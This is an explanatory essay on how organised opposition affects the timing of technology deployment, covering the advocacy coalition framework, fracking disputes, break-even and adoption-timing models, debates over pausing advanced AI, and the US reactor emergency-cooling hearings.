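# Organised opposition and the timing of technology deployment

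## Advocacy coalitions and how they change policy

Organised opposition to a technology is a lasting effort by groups to delay, limit or ban its use. Nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops faced such opposition, and advanced artificial intelligence faces it now. Those who want the technology sooner, mostly companies and investors but sometimes patients or officials, usually organise as well. The two camps can argue for decades before legislatures, regulators and courts over when people may use the technology and on what terms.

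Observers disagree about whether conflict between coalitions improves decisions or mostly blocks them. Some argue that opponents have a motive to look for hazards that a developer would rather not find, and supporters to respond with better tests, so the technology arrives later than its makers hoped but is safer. Others argue that each coalition becomes strong enough to stop the other but not to settle anything, which can keep a useful technology off the market for years or leave a harmful one in use.

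Either view could be right about a particular case, and judging between them requires an account of how organised groups change policy. A widely used one is the advocacy coalition framework, which the American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published in 1988. Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, trace it to Sabatier's decade of research on how governments carry out their laws, and to both founders' interest in the role of technical information in politics. The founders designed it for disputes in which goals clash, experts disagree and several levels of government have a say. The first studies dealt mainly with American energy and environmental policy. By 2007 researchers had added more than eighty case studies, many of them European, on subjects including sport and domestic violence. Researchers are still revising the framework, and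 Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025), in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, collect eleven recent studies along with proposals for changing it.

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, is a good example because political scientists have studied it with this framework. Drillers inject water, sand and chemicals thousands of feet underground to crack the rock and release oil or gas. Extraction companies and governments that want the tax revenue tend to favour it, while environmental groups, residents and some local authorities oppose it.

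### Subsystems, beliefs and coalitions

The framework's unit of study is the policy subsystem, which consists of everyone who regularly tries to influence policy on one subject in one territory, such as oil and gas in Colorado. Its members include legislators, agency officials and lobbyists, as well as researchers, journalists and occasionally judges who specialise in the subject. The territory matters as much as the subject. The UK government firmly backed shale gas, yet the Scottish Government announced an indefinite moratorium on fracking in 2017. Timonina, Cairney and Stephan, in *If the UK Government is 'All Out for Shale'*, explain this difference by treating Scotland as a subsystem with its own coalitions within the British one.

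Members of a subsystem hold beliefs in three layers. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature, the priority of liberty or equality, and the proper scope of governments and markets. People acquire them largely in childhood and seldom give them up. Policy core beliefs apply these convictions to one subject, including how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts, and how much authority the state should have. These also change slowly. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the rules of one programme or conditions in one locality. They change more easily because changing them takes less evidence and the agreement of fewer people. At Lake Tahoe, a mountain resort area where much of the early research took place, the main division was over whether to develop land or preserve it, but people on both sides might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes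 where erosion is severe.

In December 2011 Colorado's oil and gas commission adopted a rule requiring companies to publish the chemicals in their fracturing fluid, except for trade secrets. In *Understanding a Period of Policy Change* (2014), Heikkila, Pierce and colleagues coded the documents published by organisations involved in the rulemaking. They found that industry and environmental groups disagreed about fracking itself but partly converged on disclosure.

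An advocacy coalition consists of people from different organisations who both share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions over a period of years. Coordination may be strong, as when members draw up and carry out a common plan, or weak, as when they watch what their allies do and act to complement it. Most subsystems contain between two and five coalitions. Sceptics long doubted that people with similar beliefs really coordinate, so Weible asked participants in a Californian dispute over marine protected areas which organisations they sought to work with. The clusters in their answers overlapped with the division in policy core beliefs. It is harder to explain why members do not leave the work to others. Sabatier and Weible suggest that like-minded people can cooperate with little effort, that weak coordination demands little of them, and that members exaggerate what they stand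 to lose, but in 2007 they knew of no study that had tested these explanations.

Companies fit the framework less neatly than campaigners do, because they act for profit as well as from conviction. *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Pechmann and Hinkel, 2026) adds "material beliefs" to the framework to describe self-interested participants and their dealings with those who pursue broader social aims. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) lists an older hypothesis that leaders of groups with a cause have less freedom in the positions they take than leaders of groups with an economic stake. If so, a firm can abandon a position that has become expensive more easily than a campaign can abandon one that its supporters joined to defend.

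This applies best to subsystems that have existed for a decade or more. In a new subsystem, where people have only begun to quarrel over an issue, their policy beliefs have not yet settled. Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) find that it is largely unclear from the research how people in new subsystems organise and reach agreement. New technologies often start out in subsystems like these.

### The devil shift and the policy broker

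Opponents in a long conflict tend to see each other as stronger and more wicked than they are. Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin (1987) named this tendency in *The Devil Shift* and examined it by surveying 200 people involved in land-use and water policy at Lake Tahoe, where conflict had been intense since the mid-1960s. The tendency has two causes. People interpret new information through their existing beliefs, so two coalitions can draw opposite lessons from the same report, and each then takes the other's reading for bad faith. People also feel losses more keenly than gains and remember defeats better than victories, so an opponent who wins half the time can seem to win most of the time.

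A coalition that overestimates its opponents spends scarce money and effort on threats that are smaller than they look. This mistake is hard to correct because fear brings allies closer together and discourages the contact with opponents that might give a more accurate view of them.

In *Dealing with bad guys*, a study of nine Swiss policy processes, Fischer, Ingold and colleagues (2015) found stronger evidence that people overrate their opponents' malice than that they overrate their power, which agrees with earlier studies. Interest groups, political parties and powerful participants were more prone to this kind of error than state bodies and weak participants. In disputes over technology, overrating malice is probably more damaging than overrating power, because a coalition that thinks its opponents are dishonest has a reason to ignore their data.

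A policy broker may mediate between the coalitions. The broker's main concern is to keep the conflict within acceptable limits and reach a workable settlement. No office automatically carries this role, so researchers have to find out who plays it. Governor John Hickenlooper, who started the Colorado rulemaking, came close. In August 2011 he told the state's oil and gas association that he did not believe fracking posed a serious risk to groundwater, and that companies should disclose their chemicals to show this. The commission then began informal meetings with industry and environmental groups. Hickenlooper was hardly neutral about the risk, but a broker is defined by an interest in settlement, and he evidently had one.

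### Four routes to major change

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith distinguish minor policy change, which affects secondary matters, from major policy change, which affects the policy core and so the direction of the whole subsystem. The Colorado rule was minor by that standard because it did not change the goals of the state's oil and gas policy, though Heikkila and colleagues think it significantly affected how companies operated and dealt with the public.

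Major change is rare because the coalition that made a policy can usually protect it. A dominant coalition has more members in positions of legal authority than its rivals, and often more money or public support. The framework's founders expected the core of a policy to survive as long as that coalition stayed in power, unless a higher level of government imposed a change. Heinmiller (2023) gives a more precise condition in *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change*, arguing that defenders of the status quo can block major change while they control a veto player, an actor whose consent the change requires. Once they lose control of their last veto player, major change becomes possible, but someone still has to pursue it.

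The original explanation for how a dominant coalition loses its hold on policy was a shock from outside the subsystem, such as an economic crisis, a change of government or a decision in another field. For example, the Iranian revolution of 1979 affected American policy on car pollution through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. Such shocks shift public attention, money and access to officials from one coalition to another, and a minority coalition may become dominant as a result.

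In 2007 Sabatier and Weible added shocks from inside the subsystem. Their example is the oil spill at Santa Barbara, California, which people within the petroleum subsystem strongly influenced. Like an outside shock, an inside shock redistributes resources, but it also makes members of the dominant coalition doubt their policy core beliefs and strengthens the minority's confidence in theirs. Blame is also easier to assign. Whether a shock is inside or outside depends on the subsystem. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was an inside shock for American nuclear policy and an outside one for Sweden's.

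Policy-oriented learning is slower. It means lasting changes in beliefs or intentions about policy that come from experience or new information. It may take ten years or longer to affect policy, and it mostly changes secondary beliefs. Weible and Nohrstedt report evidence that learning within a coalition reinforces what its members already think. They report mixed results on whether opponents learn from each other, which depends partly on how fierce their conflict is.

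The remaining route is a negotiated agreement. At Lake Tahoe in the 1980s, coalitions that had fought for decades agreed on a substantial change in policy, apparently without any major shock. To explain such cases, Sabatier and Weible drew on mediation research, especially the idea of a hurting stalemate.

A stalemate, or gridlock, is a state in which neither coalition can change policy. It is called a hurting stalemate when both coalitions find the status quo unacceptable and neither has another venue, such as a court or a different level of government, in which to get what it wants. Negotiation is then the only way out. A coalition that can live with the status quo has little reason to concede anything, and Sabatier and Weible think that negotiating with it is probably a waste of time.

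British fracking looks like a stalemate that hurt only one side. *Fracking in the UK and Switzerland* (Cairney, Ingold and Fischer, 2018) compared a British government that declared itself "all out for shale" with Swiss cantons that had halted development, and found very little commercial drilling in either country. British companies needed licences from several public bodies and planning consent from local or devolved authorities, and opponents could slow the process at many of these stages. This outcome frustrated companies and ministers but suited opponents who wanted no drilling, so nothing in the situation obliged those opponents to bargain.

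A hurting stalemate is not enough on its own to produce agreement. Sabatier and Weible list eight further conditions, several of them needed because a group left out of the talks can usually go elsewhere and wreck the result. They therefore want the talks to include every significant group, even the difficult ones, and to decide by consensus, which gives each group a veto. They also ask for a neutral chair, money from more than one coalition, the same representatives over at least a year of meetings, and time for trust to grow. A good part of the dispute must be about facts. They consider a dispute almost entirely about values, such as the one over abortion, unripe for negotiation because nobody has much prospect of changing an opponent's mind.

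Pierce, Peterson and Hicks (2017), in *Policy Change*, reviewed 148 policy processes from 67 journal articles and found that they often involved more than one of these routes. Heikkila and colleagues found that both negotiation and learning contributed to Colorado's disclosure rule, along with good timing and energetic people who championed the idea. Policy can also change in ways outside these four routes. Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues, in *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change*, traced 76 changes in Colorado's oil and gas policy between 2007 and 2021, and some came from efforts to reduce conflict or followed from how officials had handled earlier issues.

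### What the framework does not supply

Keith Dowding makes a more basic criticism in another chapter titled *The advocacy coalition framework*. He judges the framework largely descriptive, with hypotheses that are mostly rather trivial and have little empirical confirmation. His criticism has some merit, because knowing that a shock, a change of mind or a negotiation came before a major policy change doesn't rule out much, and no route is sufficient by itself. Weible and Nohrstedt concede that how a coalition exploits an opening remains largely unknown. The framework is more useful as a vocabulary for comparing disputes, and as a reminder of how long they last, than for predicting any one of them.

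A different gap matters more for the timing of technology. The framework explains when policy changes, but not whether the change came at a good time. For example, learning requires a lasting change in beliefs in light of experience, but the new beliefs need not be truer than the old ones. A coalition that has only found a more effective way to argue has learned something in this sense.

It is unclear whether the Colorado rule was well timed. Heikkila and colleagues say it possibly made drilling safer for public health and the environment. *Fracking in Colorado*, a study of the same state's regulations, gives a less flattering account, in which the government investigated a rise in complaints and attributed it to a "fear of the unknown" that environmental groups had spread, without data on actual harm. On the first account, the rule was a reasonable precaution, perhaps an overdue one, since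 Wyoming and Arkansas had decided on disclosure in 2010, while on the second it was a concession to alarm. Under the framework, it is a minor change that followed negotiation and learning in either case. Choosing between the accounts would require knowing what the chemicals did to groundwater and what disclosure cost, and having a standard for calling a decision early or late.

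## What counts as good timing

A decision about a new technology comes too early if people start using the technology before anyone has found a harm that a reasonable test would have revealed, and too late if people have gone without a benefit that was safe to have. Either mistake can lead to deaths, and precautions against one usually make the other more likely.

The victims of late deployment are harder to identify than the victims of early deployment. Someone injured by a faulty product can usually identify it, complain to a regulator and sue the maker. But someone who dies of a disease that an unfinished treatment would have cured may never have heard of the treatment, and the doctor records the disease as the cause of death. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day and argues that sufficiently advanced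 AI could prevent many of these deaths. If he is right, many people die because AI development is slow, but their families would not think to blame the delay.

Sometimes the loss is a product that is never made. Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) cites research showing that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability law. Some of the missing implants might have helped patients, though nobody could say which ones. An official who approves a harmful product is therefore more likely to face angry victims than one who holds up a good product. But when a pollutant slightly raises everyone's risk of illness, no particular patient can blame it, and patients waiting for a drug sometimes organise.

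Companies left to themselves can deploy a technology too slowly or too fast. Gans notes that economists of innovation usually worry about adoption being too slow, partly because an inventor collects only part of what an invention is worth to others. But a company also pays for only part of the damage its product does, which encourages it to deploy too fast. The pace companies would choose without opposition is therefore a poor standard for judging how opposition affects timing.

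### A break-even rule

Suppose a technology is harmful with probability p. If it is safe, it brings benefits worth B a year, and if it is harmful, it does net damage of D a year. A test lasting T years would show which it is. If society deploys the technology now and it is harmful, people need L years to detect the harm and another W years to withdraw it.

Deploying now risks D for L + W years, so the expected harm is pD(L + W). Waiting for the test avoids this harm, but with probability 1 − p the technology was safe all along, and society has given up B for T years. The expected cost of waiting is therefore (1 − p)BT. Waiting pays when

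pD(L + W) > (1 − p)BT.

The break-even delay is the value of T at which the two sides are equal, the longest wait whose lost benefits are still repaid by the harm it is expected to avoid:

break-even delay = pD(L + W) / ((1 − p)B).

Suppose the probability p that a product is harmful is 0.2, its yearly benefit B if safe is 10, and its yearly damage D if harmful is 60. Detecting harm takes one year and withdrawing the product takes another. The expected harm from deploying now is 0.2 × 60 × 2 = 24. Each year of delay gives up an expected benefit of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the break-even delay is three years. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for a two-year test but not for a four-year one.

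Opposition can change every term. The table shows how the break-even delay in this example responds to one change at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| None | 3 years |
| Better monitoring detects harm in six months | 2.25 years |
| A safer design halves the yearly damage | 1.5 years |
| New evidence doubles the probability of harm to 0.4 | 8 years |
| Withdrawal takes nine years | 15 years |

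Opponents who watch a technology closely, or who push its makers into a safer design, make early deployment less dangerous and so weaken the case for waiting. That is an achievement, even if they wanted a delay. Supporters can strengthen the case for waiting. If an industry becomes so well established that regulators need a decade to remove its product, W is long, and the case for testing before deployment is much stronger.

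Opponents can also lengthen T. In the example, delay costs 8 a year, so a two-year test that avoids an expected harm of 24 yields a net gain of 8. If a dispute over procedure adds two more years without producing evidence or improving the design, the cost rises from 16 to 32 and the gain becomes a loss of 8.

If W grows without limit, so does the break-even delay. This happens with a technology that nobody can withdraw, such as an organism that reproduces in the wild. A long wait can then be worthwhile even if harm is fairly unlikely, provided that the wait settles whether the technology is harmful.

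The rule assumes a perfect test. If the test catches only half of harmful technologies, waiting avoids only half the expected harm, and the break-even delay in the example falls from three years to one and a half. A test can also raise false alarms and keep a safe technology off the market. Developers are often best placed to run a good test, but *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) explains that they have little incentive to report their beliefs about a technology's risks truthfully, because they often disagree with regulators about how far it should go. The paper proposes a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experiments, which together give the best guaranteed result however developers learn. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes something closer to the break-even choice. The regulator chooses between immediate release and a trial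 in a restricted setting, known as a sandbox, then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the product.

The rule also leaves out discounting, which means giving less weight to later costs and benefits. With discounting, the break-even delay can be finite even for an irreversible technology. If D were 30 instead of 60 and people discounted the future at 4 per cent a year, the break-even delay would be about 35 years. With D at 60, the delay would still have no limit, because the expected harm of 12 a year would always exceed the expected benefit of 8.

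Finally, the rule leaves out rivals. If a competitor will sell the same product to the same people in a year, waiting longer than that protects nobody, and the cautious developer loses its lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats a rival's catch-up time as a deadline for AI. The paper uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's most advanced AI work halted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds a similar catch-up time into a model of AI restraint, in which a follower overtakes the leader about twelve months after the leader pauses alone. That is much shorter than many of the delays the rule would otherwise justify, so the case for a long wait depends heavily on whether rivals will wait too.

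### Gradual adoption and learning from use

The break-even rule treats deployment as a single decision, but a society can let one industry use a technology while keeping it out of another. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out the best order and speed of adoption across sectors of the economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose quality grows faster. With some probability a disaster occurs, meaning that the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses. Sectors that have switched then suffer damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and some can't switch back.

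Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem less likely. A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster striking at that moment, multiplied by the chance of being stuck with the technology and by the damage that being stuck would cause. Sectors where the damage would be smallest therefore switch first. Adoption starts slowly and typically speeds up once people are fairly sure that the danger has passed.

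Their worked example starts with a 20 per cent probability of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched can't go back. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year. If the new one grows at 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years, and under their formula every sector stays on the old technology for roughly the first 18 years. By year 40 the probability of a disaster has fallen to about 3 per cent.

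If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly in this case because its potential damage grows with its quality, and because most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay loses only a small part of them. This result depends on damage being larger than the technology's output. In sectors where damage would be smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies faster adoption, although adoption should still be gradual.

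Private companies adopt too quickly in this model because they count only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax across sectors would slow adoption without correcting the order. A regulator could do better by letting low-damage sectors adopt freely and keeping the others out until a set date. An opposition coalition that concentrates on the most dangerous uses would push policy in roughly this direction. Fighting every use equally would also delay uses that should come early.

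The 40 and 60 years are only illustrations, since nobody has good estimates of the numbers used to calculate them. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger over time at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning.

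Gans shows how much depends on this assumption. He compares learning in a laboratory, which needs no deployment, with learning from use, where wider use makes harm more likely to show up. In his two-period model, a planner chooses how much to adopt, sees whether harm appears, and chooses again.

Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period, and the technology does damage of 60 per period if it is harmful, which has a probability of 0.2. Adopting for one period has an expected value of 10 − 12 = −2, so without learning the planner should refuse. But full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful. If the planner can then withdraw a harmful technology, the second period is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and zero otherwise. With a weight of 0.9 on the second period, this adds 7.2 and brings the total to 5.2. The planner should therefore adopt at once despite expecting a loss in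 the first period, as long as the probability of harm is below about 28 per cent.

The conclusion changes if nobody can reverse adoption. A planner who starts out optimistic about the technology should then hold back somewhat, because discovering harm does little to help sectors that have already adopted it. A pessimist who would otherwise refuse may still want a limited trial to learn more. If the learning can happen in a laboratory instead, there is no reason to adopt the technology just to learn about it, and an optimist facing an irreversible choice should wait, much as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.

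Which model fits depends on the technology. Gans thinks that laboratory evidence works well when test conditions resemble conditions in use, as with medicines or building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A trial of AI in schools might show that students lose motivation but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. He also suggests preparing for harm, for example by spending on cybersecurity or help for displaced workers. Such spending lowers the damage if harm occurs. In his model, when people learn from use and can reverse adoption, it also reduces the need to rush adoption in order to learn.

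*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines the two kinds of learning in a model where a regulator caps how far a developer may go and raises or holds the cap as evidence comes in. In the model, restraint now keeps open the option of stopping later. The paper concludes that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developing them had taught people a great deal.

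Hindsight is an unreliable test of timing, though. In the break-even example, the technology has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, so most people who skipped a worthwhile two-year test would cause no harm. A fair judgement of the letter depends on how likely harm seemed in 2023, whether six months would have taught researchers anything, and how quickly companies could have withdrawn a dangerous system. Later events are evidence on these questions, but they do not settle whether the request was reasonable.

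### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom argues against a long wait before deploying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, even though deployment might be impossible to reverse. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will do so eventually, and waiting for a better surgeon means living with the disease in the meantime.

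He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x can be as high as 97 per cent. This limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

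Launching later can be safer because researchers have more time to reduce the risk. In Bostrom's timing model the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, and the best moment to launch comes when another year's reduction in risk is worth no more than the chance of dying during that year. If p₀ is the risk today, r the rate at which it declines, m₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), the best delay is

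t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. With a risk of 20 per cent today, the formula gives an immediate launch if safety work cuts the risk by 1 per cent a year, because waiting achieves too little. It gives a delay of about eight months if the cut is 10 per cent a year and about two and a half years if it is 50 per cent. At 90 per cent a year the delay shortens again, to just over a year, because the work is soon done. Long delays appear only when the initial risk is very high and safety work is neither very fast nor very slow. Adding a discount rate or an aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens the delays somewhat.

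Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of general superhuman work but before they release it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. A month's delay at this stage would reduce the risk more than a month's delay earlier. He concludes that developers should build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years. When he adds safety tests to his model, the best plan has no fixed launch date. Developers release the system soon if it keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. The tests help only if those in charge are willing to act on a failure.

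The weak point in any such calculation is the estimate of how much a pause would achieve. In Gan's model, this depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The model gives a full-speed transition a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. A developer can first put all its computing power into safety research, then resume its original schedule using a smaller share of what is by then a much larger supply. If safety research is productive enough, this cuts the risk to 8 per cent with no more than a year's delay. If it is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan's central estimate, no policy can both keep the monthly risk under the model's ceiling and meet the one-year deadline.

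Bostrom doubts that real pauses would resemble the ones in his model. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. If campaigners call for a pause, fail to get it and no catastrophe follows, people may take their later warnings less seriously. A campaign could also unite AI companies and officials against safety researchers, or turn a temporary halt into a permanent ban. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these dangers are. He is less worried about a leading company using part of its lead to take precautions, since that pause would end when competitors caught up.

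In the essay *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's starting point and calls his position a form of accelerationism. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, an approach philosophers call person-affecting, so his calculation leaves out the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing. Häggström finds the omission striking because Bostrom's earlier work gave enormous weight to future people. He also thinks that stating the restriction openly lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may still draw from the paper.

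The restriction makes a very large difference. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and notes that selfish actors should accept more. Bostrom also lets his probability represent the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Critics have pointed out that his rule would then approve killing 97 per cent of people to give the remaining 3 per cent 1,400 years each, which hardly anyone would accept.

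Bostrom defends the paper by saying that it examines one moral perspective, leaves the interests of future generations for later work and does not by itself support any policy. Governments also spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live centuries from now, so the premise has some precedent in ordinary politics. But giving future people less weight is different from giving them none, and many people alive today want humanity to continue. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, arguing that old people's wish to protect their grandchildren favours a later launch, young people's concern for their parents favours an earlier one, and the two roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this covers only concern for people who already exist.

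Häggström's other main objection is about consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of extinction in return for living to 1,000. Organised opposition is one of the few ways people can refuse a technology before its makers deploy it, and on this view it has some value even if it worsens the timing by Bostrom's measure. But a delay also binds people who did not agree to it. By Bostrom's reckoning, old, ill or poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, and some of them would die during a pause that a healthy majority had chosen.

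## Opponents as producers of evidence

The break-even rule assumed that the test would happen, but someone has to pay for it, run it honestly and publish a result that may ruin a product. Opponents usually have a stronger reason to do this than developers do, which is the basis of the best argument for organised conflict.

### Why two partisans can cost less than one neutral investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) put the argument in mathematical form, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends it. Suppose a government can ban a product, release it fully or keep the present restrictions. Finding only evidence of danger justifies a ban, and finding only evidence of benefit justifies release. If investigators find both or neither, the restrictions stay. The government cannot contract to pay for good evidence, because no court could judge its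 quality, so it can only pay a bonus that depends on the decision.

Suppose it costs 1 to investigate a technology's dangers and 1 to investigate its benefits, and each investigation has a one in four chance of finding evidence. A single neutral investigator who does both will find evidence on exactly one side with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. A bonus of 5.33 for any change from the status quo would therefore earn the investigator 2 on average, just enough to cover the work. But the investigator would do better to stop after one investigation, which earns 1.33 on average for a cost of 1, because evidence from the second could cancel evidence from the first. To get both done, the government has to raise the bonus to 8, which gives the investigator an average profit of 1 from either one investigation or two. The government then pays 3 on average for work that costs 2.

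Suppose the government hires an advocate for each side and pays each one only when the decision goes that advocate's way. Each advocate wins with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, so a bonus of 5.33 pays 1 on average, which covers the cost of investigating one question. The two advocates together cost the government 2 on average. If the chance of finding evidence were one half or more, no bonus of this kind could persuade one investigator working alone to look into both questions.

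Advocates who already care about the outcome may cost even less. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, finds that they are cheaper to hire than impartial ones. In a dispute over technology, the government seldom has to hire advocates, because the company already wants to sell its product and the campaigners already want to stop it.

Beniers and colleagues divide the search for evidence into periods. If both sides search at once and one finds something early, the other can at best restore the status quo. To keep that side working, the government must reward it for the status quo too, so it sometimes pays a side that has found nothing. If the sides search in turn, the government can set the second side's reward according to what the first has found. This saves money but takes longer, or leaves each side less time to search.

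Their formulas give the figures below if each side has a 50% chance of having anything to find and, if it does, a 50% chance of finding it in each period. A period's work still costs 1.

| How the sides search | Periods needed | Chance of finding evidence that exists | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once, for two periods | 2 | 75% | 12 |
| In turn, one period each | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| In turn, two periods each | 4 | 75% | 4.5 |

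In many technology disputes, a company applies for a licence and its critics then examine the application. One argument is that this arrangement produces a thorough search for evidence at little expense, but makes the public wait longer for the technology.

The model has an important restriction, which is that agents can neither forge evidence nor hide it. Real companies and campaigns can do both.

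### From controversy to learning

Sociologists reached a similar view of conflict by studying disputes. In *Controversies as Informal Technology Assessment* (1986), Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, argued that public controversies partly serve the same purpose as the offices governments had set up to assess new technologies, which commissioned experts to forecast their effects. The participants in a controversy raise possible harms, find experts to support them and attack one another's claims, and the claims that survive are more robust than unchallenged ones.

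Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology*, compares resistance to acute pain, which signals that something is going wrong, draws attention to the trouble and leads people to change what they are doing. Bauer uses the comparison to correct a habit of treating resistance as a mere obstacle, and proposes studying its useful effects first. The comparison also suggests that resistance can be an unreliable signal, since pain can be severe when the injury is slight, and some fatal diseases cause none until it is too late.

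If resistance is a warning, its timing matters. Bauer estimates that public controversy in Europe came about 20 years after the first commercial use of nuclear power, 12 to 15 years after that of information technology and 8 to 10 years after that of biotechnology, so the warnings seem to be coming sooner. But Bauer infers these intervals from press coverage, which is also affected by events such as the 1973 oil crisis, and early controversy does not necessarily mean that harm was discovered early.

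Evidence also has to change somebody's mind, and Weible and Nohrstedt set out the advocacy coalition framework's five hypotheses about when it does. Under these hypotheses, coalitions are most likely to learn from each other when their conflict is informed and moderately intense. People attend to other matters if there is too little conflict, and put their effort into refuting their opponents if there is too much. Both sides also need the technical resources to take part, and the dispute should not set one side's core beliefs directly against the other's.

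A forum should also help coalitions learn if it is prestigious enough that professionals from both sides feel obliged to attend, and if professional norms prevail there. Coalitions should learn more readily about problems that have accepted quantitative data and theory, and about natural systems rather than social ones, because natural systems don't act strategically and are easier to control in experiments. Technical information may also change policy by changing the views of policy brokers, even when neither coalition changes its position.

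Researchers have tested these ideas unevenly and with mixed results. By 2009 they had paid most attention to the level of conflict and the forum, and least to natural systems and brokers. A study of Danish pharmacy policy found that opponents learned from each other about secondary matters, as the framework predicts, but also about the policy core, which it does not predict. *Linking Policy-Oriented Learning to Policy Change in Collaborative Environmental Governance Processes* (Koebele, 2017) draws on interviews with 40 participants in Colorado's water planning and a survey of 111. People learned more when the process had certain features and when they already liked working by consensus. Those who learned more also thought that policy had changed more, though this link may partly reflect their enthusiasm.

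Koebele also cites research that casts doubt on the hypothesis about data. High scientific certainty may hinder learning in a collaborative process because it leaves people less to discuss. If so, settled facts might help a regulator decide without helping opponents understand each other.

### The reactor cooling hearings

The American hearings on emergency reactor cooling are a good test of the evidence mechanism because critics had an unusual opportunity to cross-examine officials. In a water-cooled reactor, a broken pipe could drain the water that carries heat away from the fuel. The chain reaction would stop, but the fuel's radioactivity would still produce enough heat to melt it unless an emergency system reflooded the core within about a minute.

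The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied largely on computer programs to predict how emergency cooling systems would perform. In late 1970 engineers at its Idaho test station drained a small, electrically heated model core and injected emergency water. According to *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, a history of the episode, about 90 per cent of that water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that a real system would fail, but the test did show that the programs could be badly wrong.

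In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety criteria that every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1974 chapter by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel. The main critics belonged to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Henry Kendall, a physicist, did the technical analysis, and Daniel Ford, a young economist, gathered the documents and questioned witnesses. The criteria were based on the assumption that fuel rods would keep their shape in an accident. Ford and Kendall found that in tests at the AEC's own Oak Ridge laboratory, rods had swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted maximum. The AEC had cancelled funding for those tests the same month it issued the criteria.

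When the critics raised the problem in licensing cases, the AEC moved it to a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972. It lasted 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The critics' main achievement was bringing out doubts that the AEC's staff already had. After the critics threatened a lawsuit, the AEC released internal memoranda. In one, written weeks before the interim criteria appeared, two of its reactor specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned that the calculations gave no clear basis for licensing. P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his reservations. J. Curtis Haire, who ran the nuclear safety programme at Idaho, testified that the AEC inhibited free discussion of safety in his laboratory's reports, apparently to avoid public inquiries.

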